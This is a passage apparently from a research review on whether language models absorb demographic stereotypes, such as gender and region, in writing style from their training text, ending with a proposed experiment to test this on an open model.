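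*Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling* (Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 10,808 songs. The best model identified the singer's gender from the lyrics 76% of the time and the singer's region 44% of the time, compared with 50% and about 17% for random guessing. Most models guessed North America too often. The researchers had first translated all the lyrics into English, which removes much of the original style, so the models probably relied mainly on subject matter and cultural references.

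Guessing a writer's identity from a text is the reverse of matching a style to a stated identity. A model that treats formality as a sign of age might also write more formally for a 45-year-old, but neither study tested this.

### How far the claim holds for style

For gender and occupation, there is good evidence that the training text contains the stereotyped associations. Before post-training, models match the direction of these associations more closely than their size, and post-training can reverse the direction. Experiments support the claim that the training text causes the bias, but editing the most obvious sentences removes only part of it. The evidence on nationality covers whether the text contains the associations and whether models reproduce them, and it mostly concerns sentiment, food and clothes.

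All three claims remain plausible but untested for a writer's style. Some findings also fit poorly with the idea that models simply copy local stereotypes. For example, Pauli and colleagues' data show no link between a language's gap in tone and national gender inequality. Post-training is a credible partial cause, because at least one reward model scores answers higher when they are tailored to the stated gender.

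Researchers could test the claims directly with an open model. They could search its training text for letters whose writers identify themselves as women or men, and for fictional letters by female and male characters. If the gap between the letters the model writes as a woman and as a man were closer to the gap in the fictional letters than to the gap in the real ones, the model would probably have learned a stereotype. Swapping the writers' stated genders in one of the two sets and repeating the training would show whether that set was responsible. Measuring the gap after each stage of post-training would show how much of it came from post-training.
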